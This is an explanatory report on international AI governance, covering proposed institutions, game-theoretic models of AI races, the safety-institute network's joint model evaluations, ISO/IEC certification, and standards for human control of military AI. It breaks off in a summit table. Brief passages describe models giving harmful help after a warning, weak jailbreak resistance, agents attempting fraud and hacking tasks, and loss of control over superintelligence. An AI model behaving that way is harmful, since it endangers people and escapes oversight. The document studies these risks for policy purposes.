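# International institutions for AI safety and military-use standards

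## What international institutions for AI are meant to do

International institutions for artificial intelligence are the organisations, agreements and recurring meetings through which governments deal with AI together. A few exist already, such as the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 group of wealthy democracies agreed in 2023. Many more have only been proposed, including an inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy, a shared laboratory and a panel of scientists like the one that reports on climate change. Some advocates want these institutions to help poorer countries share in the benefits of AI, and others want them to spare companies from conflicting national rules. The most contested purpose is safety, which here means preventing one country's AI from harming people in another.

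### How one country's AI can harm another

Most of the worry concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Building one takes a great deal of compute, the processing used to train or run a model, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. Few companies and fewer countries can afford enough of it, but this barrier is temporary. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a dangerous ability at the frontier today may become cheap before treaty negotiations have made much progress.

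Misuse is the simplest way for harm to cross a border. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) gives the example of someone in one country using a system from a second country against a third, for instance in a cyberattack. Accidents can also cross borders, since a system that behaves well in testing may fail in unfamiliar circumstances, and the temptation to put systems in charge of important things grows as they become more capable. The extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer constrain what a system does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a "public cost" because it threatens the developer's rivals as much as the developer. A race to develop AI makes all these risks worse, because a government that fears coming second has a reason to skip slow work such as testing and safety research.

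National law can address some of these dangers. A state can regulate its own laboratories and the products on its market, and states with large markets or chip suppliers can influence conduct abroad through import rules and export controls. But no state can license a foreign laboratory, and its own residents can often use foreign models over the internet. Ho and colleagues conclude that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the state that adopts it. Domestic rules also face political opponents, who already argue that regulation lets a competitor take the lead. That argument becomes more persuasive as the benefits of leading grow.

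Governments have responded partly by creating AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The United Kingdom founded one in November 2023 and the United States soon followed, though some of these bodies now use other names. An institute can discover that a model is dangerous, but it has no power over a model that a foreign company declines to show it.

### Norms, standards, commitments and treaties

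Proposals for cooperation involve very different degrees of obligation, so it helps to distinguish norms, standards, commitments and treaties. A norm is a shared expectation about conduct and may be unwritten. A standard is an agreed requirement or test method, more exact than a norm and voluntary unless a law or treaty makes it binding. A commitment is a promise by a particular state or company, such as the voluntary pledges that the US government obtained from AI companies in July 2023. A treaty is a written agreement that binds its parties under international law.

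A rule's legal force can differ from its practical effect. Ho and colleagues point to aviation, where states close their airspace to flights from countries without certification under the international system, which gives a technical standard more practical effect than many treaties have. A treaty without inspection may bind every state without assuring any of them that the others are complying.

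### A problem of incentives or a problem of trust

States may need an institution to stop a race even when it endangers all of them. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two explanations, and they call for different remedies.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out both in numbers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means systems at least as able as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Two states each choose between restraint and racing. Each cell below lists State 1's payoff first. The numbers only rank the outcomes, with higher numbers being better.

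**Table 1. A prisoner's dilemma**

| | State 2 restrains | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **State 1 races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If State 2 holds back, State 1 gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If State 2 races, State 1 gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing gives State 1 the higher payoff in both cases, and the same is true for State 2, so both race and get 2 when they could each have had 3. Better information would not help, because a state that knew its rival would hold back would still do better by racing. The problem is one of incentives, and solving it requires changing the payoffs by penalizing racing or rewarding restraint.

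**Table 2. A trust dilemma, or stag hunt**

| | State 2 restrains | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 restrains** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **State 1 races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now State 1 prefers restraint (5 against 3) if State 2 shows restraint, and racing (1 against 0) if State 2 races. Joint restraint and a joint race are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither state gains by changing course alone. Doubt about each other keeps the states from joint restraint, the better outcome. With these payoffs, State 1 should hold back if it believes the chance that State 2 will do the same is above one in three. Evidence can provide that confidence, so a trust problem calls for verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement.

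Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present Table 1 as the view of people who favour racing and Table 2 as their own. In Table 2, catastrophic risk lowers the value of a joint race from 2 to 1, doubts about whether the winner could dominate everybody else lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, and the added benefits of cooperation raise the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5. The tables do more to clarify the disagreement than to settle it, because someone who accepts the catastrophic risk but neither of the other changes still faces a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing alone is worth 4 and joint restraint only 3.

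A model from the American research organisation RAND shows that the quarrel depends on how the gain from racing compares with the shared harm it risks. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) let *A* be the value of reaching artificial general intelligence first and *B* the value of reaching it second. If only one country accelerates, the slower country still arrives first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm *c*, which stands for misuse, loss of control or war. The expected gain from accelerating against a careful rival is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). When this exceeds *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When it is smaller, they are in a coordination game with the structure of Table 2.

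Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, so the gain is 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2. With these values, a shared cost of 1 produces the prisoner's dilemma and a shared cost of 3 produces the trust problem. In both cases, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, because the rival's acceleration already imposes the shared cost on everyone.

### The case for the trust dilemma

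Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a trust dilemma. They borrow two assumptions from people who want the United States to race. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to undermine even a rival's nuclear deterrent. The second is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean and care above all about their own survival.

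They then argue that the same assumptions count against racing. A rival that sees such an advantage coming has reason to attack before the project is complete. Losing control of a system able to defeat the armed forces of great powers would be ruinous, and the system would probably have improved too quickly for control methods to keep up. Even if it stayed under control, the few people controlling it could overpower their own country's institutions. A state that understood all this would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would race only because it expected others to.

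Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for restraint against a racer. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. They therefore claim that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. This argument depends heavily on how much higher the payoff for joint restraint is than the others.

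Whether states hold back also depends on what they believe. Katzke and Futerman imagine a United States that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America abstains. It considers both outcomes equally bad and the worst possible, so it races. If it were assured that the chance of China building one was below 10%, it would abstain, which supports their case for verification. The example also shows that fear of catastrophe alone doesn't make states hold back.

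Other models find the trust dilemma in only part of the range. Roussel and colleagues describe four "worlds": both states pause whatever the other does, both race, both face the trust dilemma, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the rivals are evenly matched, the winner takes all and there is little technical uncertainty, their formulas produce a trust dilemma when catastrophe is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Below that range both race, and above it both pause whatever the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates a simpler threshold. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of doom turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but if doom is only as bad as winning is good, the chance must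 reach 50%.

States may prefer racing together to holding back together. In each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn 2 each, while two safe players earn 1 each. Only the risk that accumulates over the whole race can make mutual safety the better outcome. Two consistently safe players expect a total of 59 each, and two consistently unsafe players expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so safety yields more once the accumulated risk passes roughly 13%. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that cumulative shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

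Which game applies depends on the size of the shared danger, about which governments may disagree, and probably on the activity. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, matches races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. That seems about right, because two states might trust each other to share a test method long before either would trust the other not to build a weapon.

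### What an institution can do about it

Ho and colleagues list eight functions that international bodies could perform. Four concern research and access: safety research, consensus on opportunities and risks, the development of frontier AI, and its distribution. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as compute. The paper groups these functions into four models. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, an Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a Frontier AI Collaborative would widen access, and an AI Safety Project would do technical research.

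In *International AI Institutions* (2023), a review from the legal research institute LawAI, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos sort 49 proposals for new bodies into seven models.

| Model in the LawAI review | A known body of this kind | Nearest model in Ho and colleagues | A difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Commission on Frontier AI | Experts disagree, and companies hold much of the data |
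| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | G7 | None | Wide membership can mean weak agreements |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Standards may lag behind the technology |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Advanced AI Governance Organization, if it monitors | Inspectors cannot account for AI as they do for nuclear material |
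| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | None | A response after deployment may come too late |
| International joint research | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | AI Safety Project | It may draw safety researchers away from the companies |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Frontier AI Collaborative | It may spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones |

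The two payoff tables help explain this list. Monitoring addresses the trust problem by letting each state see what the other is doing. Enforcement addresses the incentive problem by penalizing racing, and access to benefits can do the same by rewarding restraint. A scientific panel acts at an earlier stage, by influencing what governments believe about the shared cost *c*. If Abraham and colleagues are right, a credible panel could move two states from Table 1 to Table 2 without inspections, but only if both governments believed it.

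A proposal can therefore fail by solving the wrong problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, detecting violations achieves little if they have no consequences. Heavy penalties add little when states only want reassurance, and they may drive away the members whose participation matters most. Monitoring also involves a transparency-security trade-off, because the access that proves compliance may expose secrets.

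These functions may not each need a new organisation. The LawAI review notes that states increasingly prefer to adapt existing bodies and sign non-binding agreements. Microsoft concluded from its study of older institutions that choosing the right functions matters more than choosing the right analogy.

### Main events, 2023–2026

Microsoft describes the steps the G7 and UN took in 2023 and early 2024. Roussel and colleagues describe the Bletchley and Seoul agreements and the 2025 call for a prohibition.

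- **February 2023:** The Netherlands hosts the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).
- **May 2023:** Japan launches the Hiroshima AI Process at the G7.
- **October 2023:** The G7 agrees a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.
- **November 2023:** Twenty-eight countries sign the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit.
- **March 2024:** The UN General Assembly adopts a resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
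- **April 2024:** The United Kingdom and the United States agree to cooperate on AI safety.
- **May 2024:** Governments meeting in Seoul agree to form a network of AI safety institutes.
- **September 2024:** South Korea hosts the second REAIM summit.
- **February 2025:** France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- **August 2025:** The UN General Assembly establishes a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance.
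- **October 2025:** The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, publishes a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe.
- **February 2026:** Spain hosts the third REAIM summit, and India hosts the AI Impact Summit.

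## Safety standards that several countries share

The term "safety standard" covers both requirements and test methods, so governments can agree on a standard and still have settled very little. For example, if several countries want a standard for the ability of AI models to carry out cyberattacks, they could mean any of five things (the 30% limit is only an illustration).

| Kind of agreement | What it settles | For cyberattack ability |
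|---|---|---|
| Measurement method | How to test | Every country gives the model the same 40 hacking exercises, with the same tools, number of attempts and scoring |
| Performance threshold | Which result is too high | A model that solves more than 30% of the exercises needs extra safeguards before release |
| Management-process standard | What the developer must do, whatever the score | The company puts someone in charge, tests before each release, keeps records and fixes the problems it finds |
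| Certification | Who confirms compliance | An outside body attests that the model or the company meets the criteria |
| Mutual recognition | Whose confirmation counts abroad | Japan accepts a Canadian certificate without repeating the test |

A certificate's value depends on its criteria. *AI Certification* (2021) notes that these can be voluntary ethical principles or mandatory legal requirements. A company could hold a certificate for its management process and still sell a model that scores far above the 30% limit.

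### The network of safety institutes

Governments have so far cooperated mainly on measurement methods, through a network of AI safety institutes. They agreed in Seoul to form the network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) presents this as a new focus that reflects the pace of AI development. The change was probably smaller than the new name suggests, because the network's three joint tests had been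 about measurement from the start. In all three, the organisers cared more about improving the methods than about the scores.

For the pilot, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, in October and November 2024. They used public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. On school arithmetic problems, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's first test, 94.8% in the British test and 96.4% in the American one. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced the gap to differences in how each team's software picked the answer out of the model's text and in how much text the model could write. After the teams debugged their code together, the score in Singapore's test rose to 96.2%.

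The teams' scores differed more on a reading test, and debugging could not eliminate the difference. The British team scored the model at 73.3, the Singaporean team at 77.5 and the American team at 82.7. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining its instructions. The other teams gave it basic instructions, so they were measuring something slightly different.

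In the next exercise, members checked whether models that refuse harmful requests in English also refuse them in other languages. The United States had helped lead the pilot but did not take part in this exercise or the one after it. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, ranging from English and Mandarin to Kiswahili and Telugu. Both models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. The participants translated over 6,000 prompts covering five kinds of harm: privacy violations, violent crime, non-violent crime, breaches of intellectual property, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). A third model judged the answers, and people who knew the languages checked its judgements.

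The human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time. The AI judge disagreed with the humans on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. In the most common kind of disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful help, so an institute that relied on the AI judge alone would probably have overestimated the models' safety. Small differences between languages mean little, because the results come from a single run and most languages had few reviewers.

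*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) criticises how this exercise divided the work, classing it as "extractive collaboration". Singapore ran the tests on its own platform and built the scoring tools, while Kenya did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks for the next exercise, which partly addressed the criticism.

That exercise, which the network presented in July 2025, tested agents, AI systems that plan their own steps and use tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two strands of work. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. One agent behaved acceptably in about 46% of tasks on average and the other in about 23%, far below the rates in the earlier exercise.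 These figures mix safety with competence, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not complete it. The Canadian team found that agents often left harmful tasks half finished in Farsi because they could not work the tools, and expected the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

The British led the strand on cyberattacks. Two open models attempted 40 professional-level hacking exercises from a benchmark called Cybench and 79 from another, InterCode, with ten attempts at each. Success rates depended more on the benchmark than on anything else the teams varied. With the standard prompt, the models succeeded in 56.5% and 67.5% of attempts on InterCode, but only 8.2% and 10.5% on Cybench. Doubling the amount of text each model could process or removing a single tool made almost no difference. Making the output more random lowered one model's success rate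 and left the other's unchanged.

Faults in the test affected the results. A search of the logs found signs of technical problems, such as missing files, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one exercise the instructions misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The scoring rule also affects the results. One model solved 39 of the 79 InterCode exercises on some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same on 45. All of those exercises count as solved if one success in ten is enough, but averaging the attempts gives a much lower score. One success may be the better measure for a rule about dangerous abilities, because an attacker can keep trying.

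### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the members listed eight points of agreement, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Most describe good scientific practice. Evaluators should decide what they are measuring before they begin, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, estimate the uncertainty and consider more than one language. The network's US member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), was more guarded, describing the consensus as "preliminary" and promising to keep advocating for US interests.

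The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science followed in July 2026 with its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which is more exact. It advises evaluators to tune their prompts on one set of questions and report scores only on another, and suggests 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score as a starting point. It also advises them to record whether the model's safeguards were switched on and to check AI judges against human ones. This advice would have made the reason for the gap on the pilot's reading test easy to find, but it would not have closed the gap, because it lets evaluators choose their prompts to suit their purpose.

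The guidance covers only automated testing of models on existing benchmarks. It leaves out agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. It also leaves out the interpretation of results, where a performance threshold would have to be applied.

Members have not agreed how much evaluators should reveal about their tests, which is a serious difficulty when testing for cyberattack ability. Developers may train on public exercises and raise their scores without a matching gain in ability, but other countries cannot check results from secret ones. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Canadian institute's approach, which is to be as open as possible about aims and methods while withholding dangerous test data and ways around safeguards. The problem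 hardly arose in the joint tests because they relied mainly on public benchmarks and open models.

### Whether common tests must come before common rules

The pilot shows why some people would settle the tests first. If a treaty restricted any model scoring above 80 on the reading test, the Americans, with 82.7, would report a violation. The British and the Singaporeans would find none, although all three had honestly tested the same model. Friendly governments could resolve the disagreement by comparing logs, but rivals could suspect each other of cheating. A government that wanted to avoid the restriction could also use the weaker prompts.

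The objection is that this could delay rules for years. The network took twenty months to produce its first guidance, which still doesn't cover agents. AI will keep changing faster than any committee can revise its tests, and a government that dislikes regulation can always say the science isn't ready. Some legislators have gone ahead anyway. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a Chinese-led expert report, notes that EU obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and that South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026.

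Many useful rules don't require countries to score AI systems the same way. Duties to test before release and to report accidents can work even if each country uses its own tests. The case for agreeing on shared tests before setting standards is therefore strong for performance thresholds but fairly weak for process standards such as these.

Biologists wrote safety rules for experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material spliced together from different organisms, before anyone could measure the danger. In 1974 a group of American scientists led by Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to pause some of these experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. They sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each level with precautions, from ordinary good laboratory practice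 to specially sealed facilities. They also recommended using bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and advised against doing the most dangerous experiments.

None of this was binding until June 1976, when the US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines and made them a condition of its grants. The agency's funding also gave it influence over work done abroad. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated patients in Israel and Italy with recombinant DNA without the necessary approval, and lost federal grants as a result. The agency relaxed the guidelines within a few years of issuing them, as experience suggested the early fears had been too great.

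Asilomar is good evidence that rules can start from rough estimates if someone revises them later. It is weaker evidence that scientists can regulate themselves, because a funder that most of the field depended on enforced the rules. Companies that paid for their own research followed the guidelines only voluntarily.

### Company promises and ISO/IEC certificates

Most frontier AI developers rely mainly on private money, so no public funder can set conditions for them, and much of what they have offered governments consists of promises. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and others joined later. The signatories promised to define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. Chinese companies have signed a separate commitment through an industry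 alliance.

Each company that signed the Seoul commitments sets its own thresholds, so two companies can both comply and still release models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are. The World Internet Conference finds that company practice is moving from general principles towards specific requirements for testing and release, but that outsiders cannot easily tell from a company's own statements whether its safeguards are fully in place. It suggests, among other remedies, that governments use the record of a company's commitments in public procurement, which would give governments a little of the influence that the National Institutes of Health had over biologists.

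Formal standards bodies provide a more regular check. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023 and covers management processes. It requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems, keep records and correct its failings. Outside auditors can certify an organisation against it, and a 2025 companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for those auditors. But ISO/IEC 42001 does not limit what a model may be able to do. In the cyberattack example, it would help to show that a company has a process for dealing with a worrying test result, but it does not define which results are worrying.

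Other countries will accept a certificate only if they also trust the body that issued it. In other industries, national accreditation bodies check the certifiers, and international networks of these bodies accept one another's checks. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that the main networks, the International Accreditation Forum and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, must extend this system to AI. Companies would then avoid paying for the same assessment in several countries. Extending the system seems achievable for management processes, which auditors already know how to examine. Certifying a model's abilities would be harder while institutes' results can still differ by nine points on a reading test.

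### Certifying a country's regulator

Another approach is to certify countries. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an international organisation that would judge whether each state oversees its AI developers properly, without inspecting the developers itself. They borrow partly from civil aviation, which works like this:

1. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, adopts safety standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes them as presumptively binding on ICAO's member states.
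2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and supervises its own airlines.
3. ICAO audits how well the state does this. By January 2025 ICAO had carried out audit activities in 187 member states, or 97% of them.
4. Other states decide what to do about a weak regulator. The United States makes its own assessments, with a checklist that the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013) divides into eight elements, including aviation law, operating regulations and the structure of the regulator. It puts a country that meets ICAO standards in Category 1 and one that does not in Category 2.
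5. Airlines from a Category 2 country cannot start new services to the United States. They can usually keep their existing ones, but may face extra inspections. If the problems continue, *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA)* explains, the FAA can recommend that the US government suspend or revoke their permission to operate.

The FAA's programme assesses foreign regulators rather than individual airlines, but the penalty for a poor rating falls on the country's airlines. The FAA began work on it after a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990. When Costa Rica lost its Category 1 rating in 2019, the Flight Safety Foundation reported that its airlines could keep their current US services but not add to them. By April 2025 Costa Rica was back in Category 1, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), while Bangladesh was in Category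 2. Barring new services until the rating is restored gives a government a reason to improve its regulator while letting its airlines keep flying their existing routes.

For AI, Trager and colleagues suggest that states ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, much as some environmental treaties restrict trade with non-members. States could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. The arrangement would help preserve secrecy because international auditors would look mainly at a regulator's laws, staff and inspection records, so a company might never have to show its model to a foreigner. Everyone else would depend on the national regulator's honesty and skill. Skill is scarce even in aviation, where ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022 2024* gives states a score of only about 63% for qualified technical staff.

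AI also differs from aviation in other ways. Officials can refuse to let an aircraft land, but anyone can download an open-weight model from abroad. The penalty also works best on countries that need access to a larger market. Costa Rica needed its American routes, but a smaller country probably could not force the United States or China to reform its AI regulator by refusing to buy American or Chinese products. Certification might therefore be better at stopping developers from moving to countries with weak rules than at restraining the countries where most frontier developers are now.

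### Recognising results across the divide with China

In November 2026, a World Internet Conference report set out a route for countries to recognize each other's AI safety test results. Researchers at Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance wrote it, with a co-lead from the University of Cambridge and contributors from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. The report does not represent the Chinese government's position and does not cover military uses. It proposes that countries first exchange methods and run joint evaluations, and only then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". They would agree on test conditions and ways of presenting results, build benchmarks together, and jointly try to break models' safeguards under controlled conditions. The report suggests starting with agents, high-risk applications, cyberattacks and fraud, critical systems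 and biosecurity.

This is similar to what the institutes' network has been doing without China, and both start with methods. The plan goes further by making mutual recognition an eventual aim, but it sets no date and does not specify whose results would be recognised. Few countries are ready for that step. The report assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for recognising one another's certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders.

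Another risk is that countries will develop two separate sets of tests. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, which could become a second venue for this work. Repeating the 2024 pilot with a Chinese institute would be a simple way to find out how much the methods differ. If the participants again used an open model and public benchmarks, neither side would have to reveal secrets. They would learn much less about whether either side would accept the other's results on cyberattacks or biological weapons, because the most useful test questions in those areas are also the ones governments most want to hide.

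## Standards for responsible military use

The World Internet Conference's plan does not cover military uses of AI. Governments discuss those in separate meetings. A military-use standard is an agreed requirement for how armed forces develop, test or use AI. It may apply to weapons, software that advises people, or systems leaders use to give orders. A rule that suits one of these can be useless for another.

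The most disputed weapons are autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Decision-support software proposes targets or courses of action, and people decide what to do. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) gives the example of the Maven Smart System, which US forces used to help identify targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April 2026.

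Command systems are the sensors, computers and communication links that carry warnings to leaders and orders to their forces, including orders to use nuclear weapons. AI in these systems could cause a disaster without controlling any weapon. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, describes experts' fear that false or corrupted data could lead to a hasty or misguided nuclear launch.

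If states banned only weapons that choose their own targets, an air force could still have software choose targets for pilots to bomb. The ban would not cover this, even if the pilots and their commanders never questioned the software's choices.

### Rival wordings for human control

Almost every proposed standard calls for human control, meaning that people can understand, direct and stop a system's actions. States disagree on how much control people need, and they express much of that disagreement in disputes over wording.

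Many campaigners and governments prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 began to promote in 2013. It has no agreed definition, but its supporters generally want the people in charge to know how a weapon works and what it is likely to hit, to limit where and for how long it operates, and to be able to intervene. They chose "meaningful" to exclude cases where a person presses a button whenever a computer prompts them to.

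A US Department of Defense directive, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise that judgment, but not that anyone approve each shot. The United States holds that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that a commander can exercise judgment in advance by deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon. This wording permits more than "meaningful human control" does, although a lenient reading could make the two almost equivalent.

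Engineers and officers often describe human control by whether a person is "in the loop" or "on the loop". A system with a human in the loop cannot attack until a person approves the target. A system with a human on the loop attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. These terms describe who acts at the moment of firing, but not whether that person knows enough to act well.

### Two hard cases

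A warship that detects a missile 14 kilometres away, approaching at 700 metres a second, has 20 seconds to respond. If the ship's last defence is a rapid-fire gun with a range of two kilometres, the missile crosses that distance in under three seconds. Nobody can examine and approve a target in that time, so navies have guns that fire by themselves once the crew has switched them to automatic.

Suppose software proposes 60 targets an hour to an officer who needs ten minutes to check each one properly. He can check only six an hour. If he approves the other 54 unchecked, and the software is wrong about one target in twenty, those 54 will include 2.7 mistakes on average. The army could have every target checked by assigning ten officers instead of one, or by limiting the software to six targets an hour, but the limit would give up the speed for which the army probably bought the software.

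| Wording | The gun that must fire within seconds | The officer who approves targets faster than he can check them |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Permitted if the crew limits where, when and at what the gun fires, and can switch it off | Forbidden, because most of his approvals add nothing to the software's choice |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Permitted | Open to argument, since a commander may have judged the software reliable enough |
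| Human in the loop | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Human on the loop | Permitted, though the supervisor may have no time to stop it | Permitted, since he does more than the rule requires |

A strict requirement for a human in the loop wrongly forbids a gun that automatically defends a ship against an object few people would mistake for a civilian, and it wrongly permits an officer to approve the deaths of people he knows nothing about.

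The gun carries some risk, as an accident with a larger air-defence system shows. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both of its crew, after the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile. Having a human in the loop did not prevent the accident. A British military inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. It also traced several of the causes to earlier choices, such as the broad criteria for classifying something as a missile. For very fast weapons, people have to exercise most of their control through those earlier choices.

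In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some of them said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was male, although they knew the program was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examined targets independently. Outsiders cannot determine which account is right without records that the military keeps secret.

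According to Klare, many of the governments and experts who met in Geneva in June 2026 warned that military AI raises the risk of escalation and civilian casualties, because it leaves less time for informed human judgment and creates more room for errors and malfunctions. A standard to address this would have to cover an officer's workload and information as well as his authority to refuse. An armed force could test whether its officers have enough time and information by planting false targets in an exercise and counting how many they reject. It could share the method with other countries without revealing how its software works, but it would have good reason to hide a poor score.

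### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. It is not legally binding. Governments that endorse it accept that their armed forces should:

- give AI systems clear, well-defined uses and test them throughout their working lives
- train the people who use or approve them
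- conduct legal reviews, and have senior officials oversee the uses with the gravest consequences
- keep methods and data open to audit
- be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off

Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The closest it comes to a rule on human control is that armed forces should use AI within a responsible human chain of command. Both hard cases, the ship's gun and the hurried officer, could meet this standard because each has a commander. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States left this out of the November text.

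### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea, neither a great power, started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which have produced three non-binding documents. The 2023 Call to Action was mostly an agreement to keep discussing the subject and an invitation to write national strategies. The 2024 Blueprint for Action covered principles such as respect for international law and human responsibility in more detail.

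The third document, Pathways to Action, came out of the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, describes its 20 principles. They affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing and training. Under the principles, states should also share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security". Human responsibility is a weaker requirement than human control, since an officer can be responsible for an attack he had no realistic chance to prevent.

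| Summit | Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
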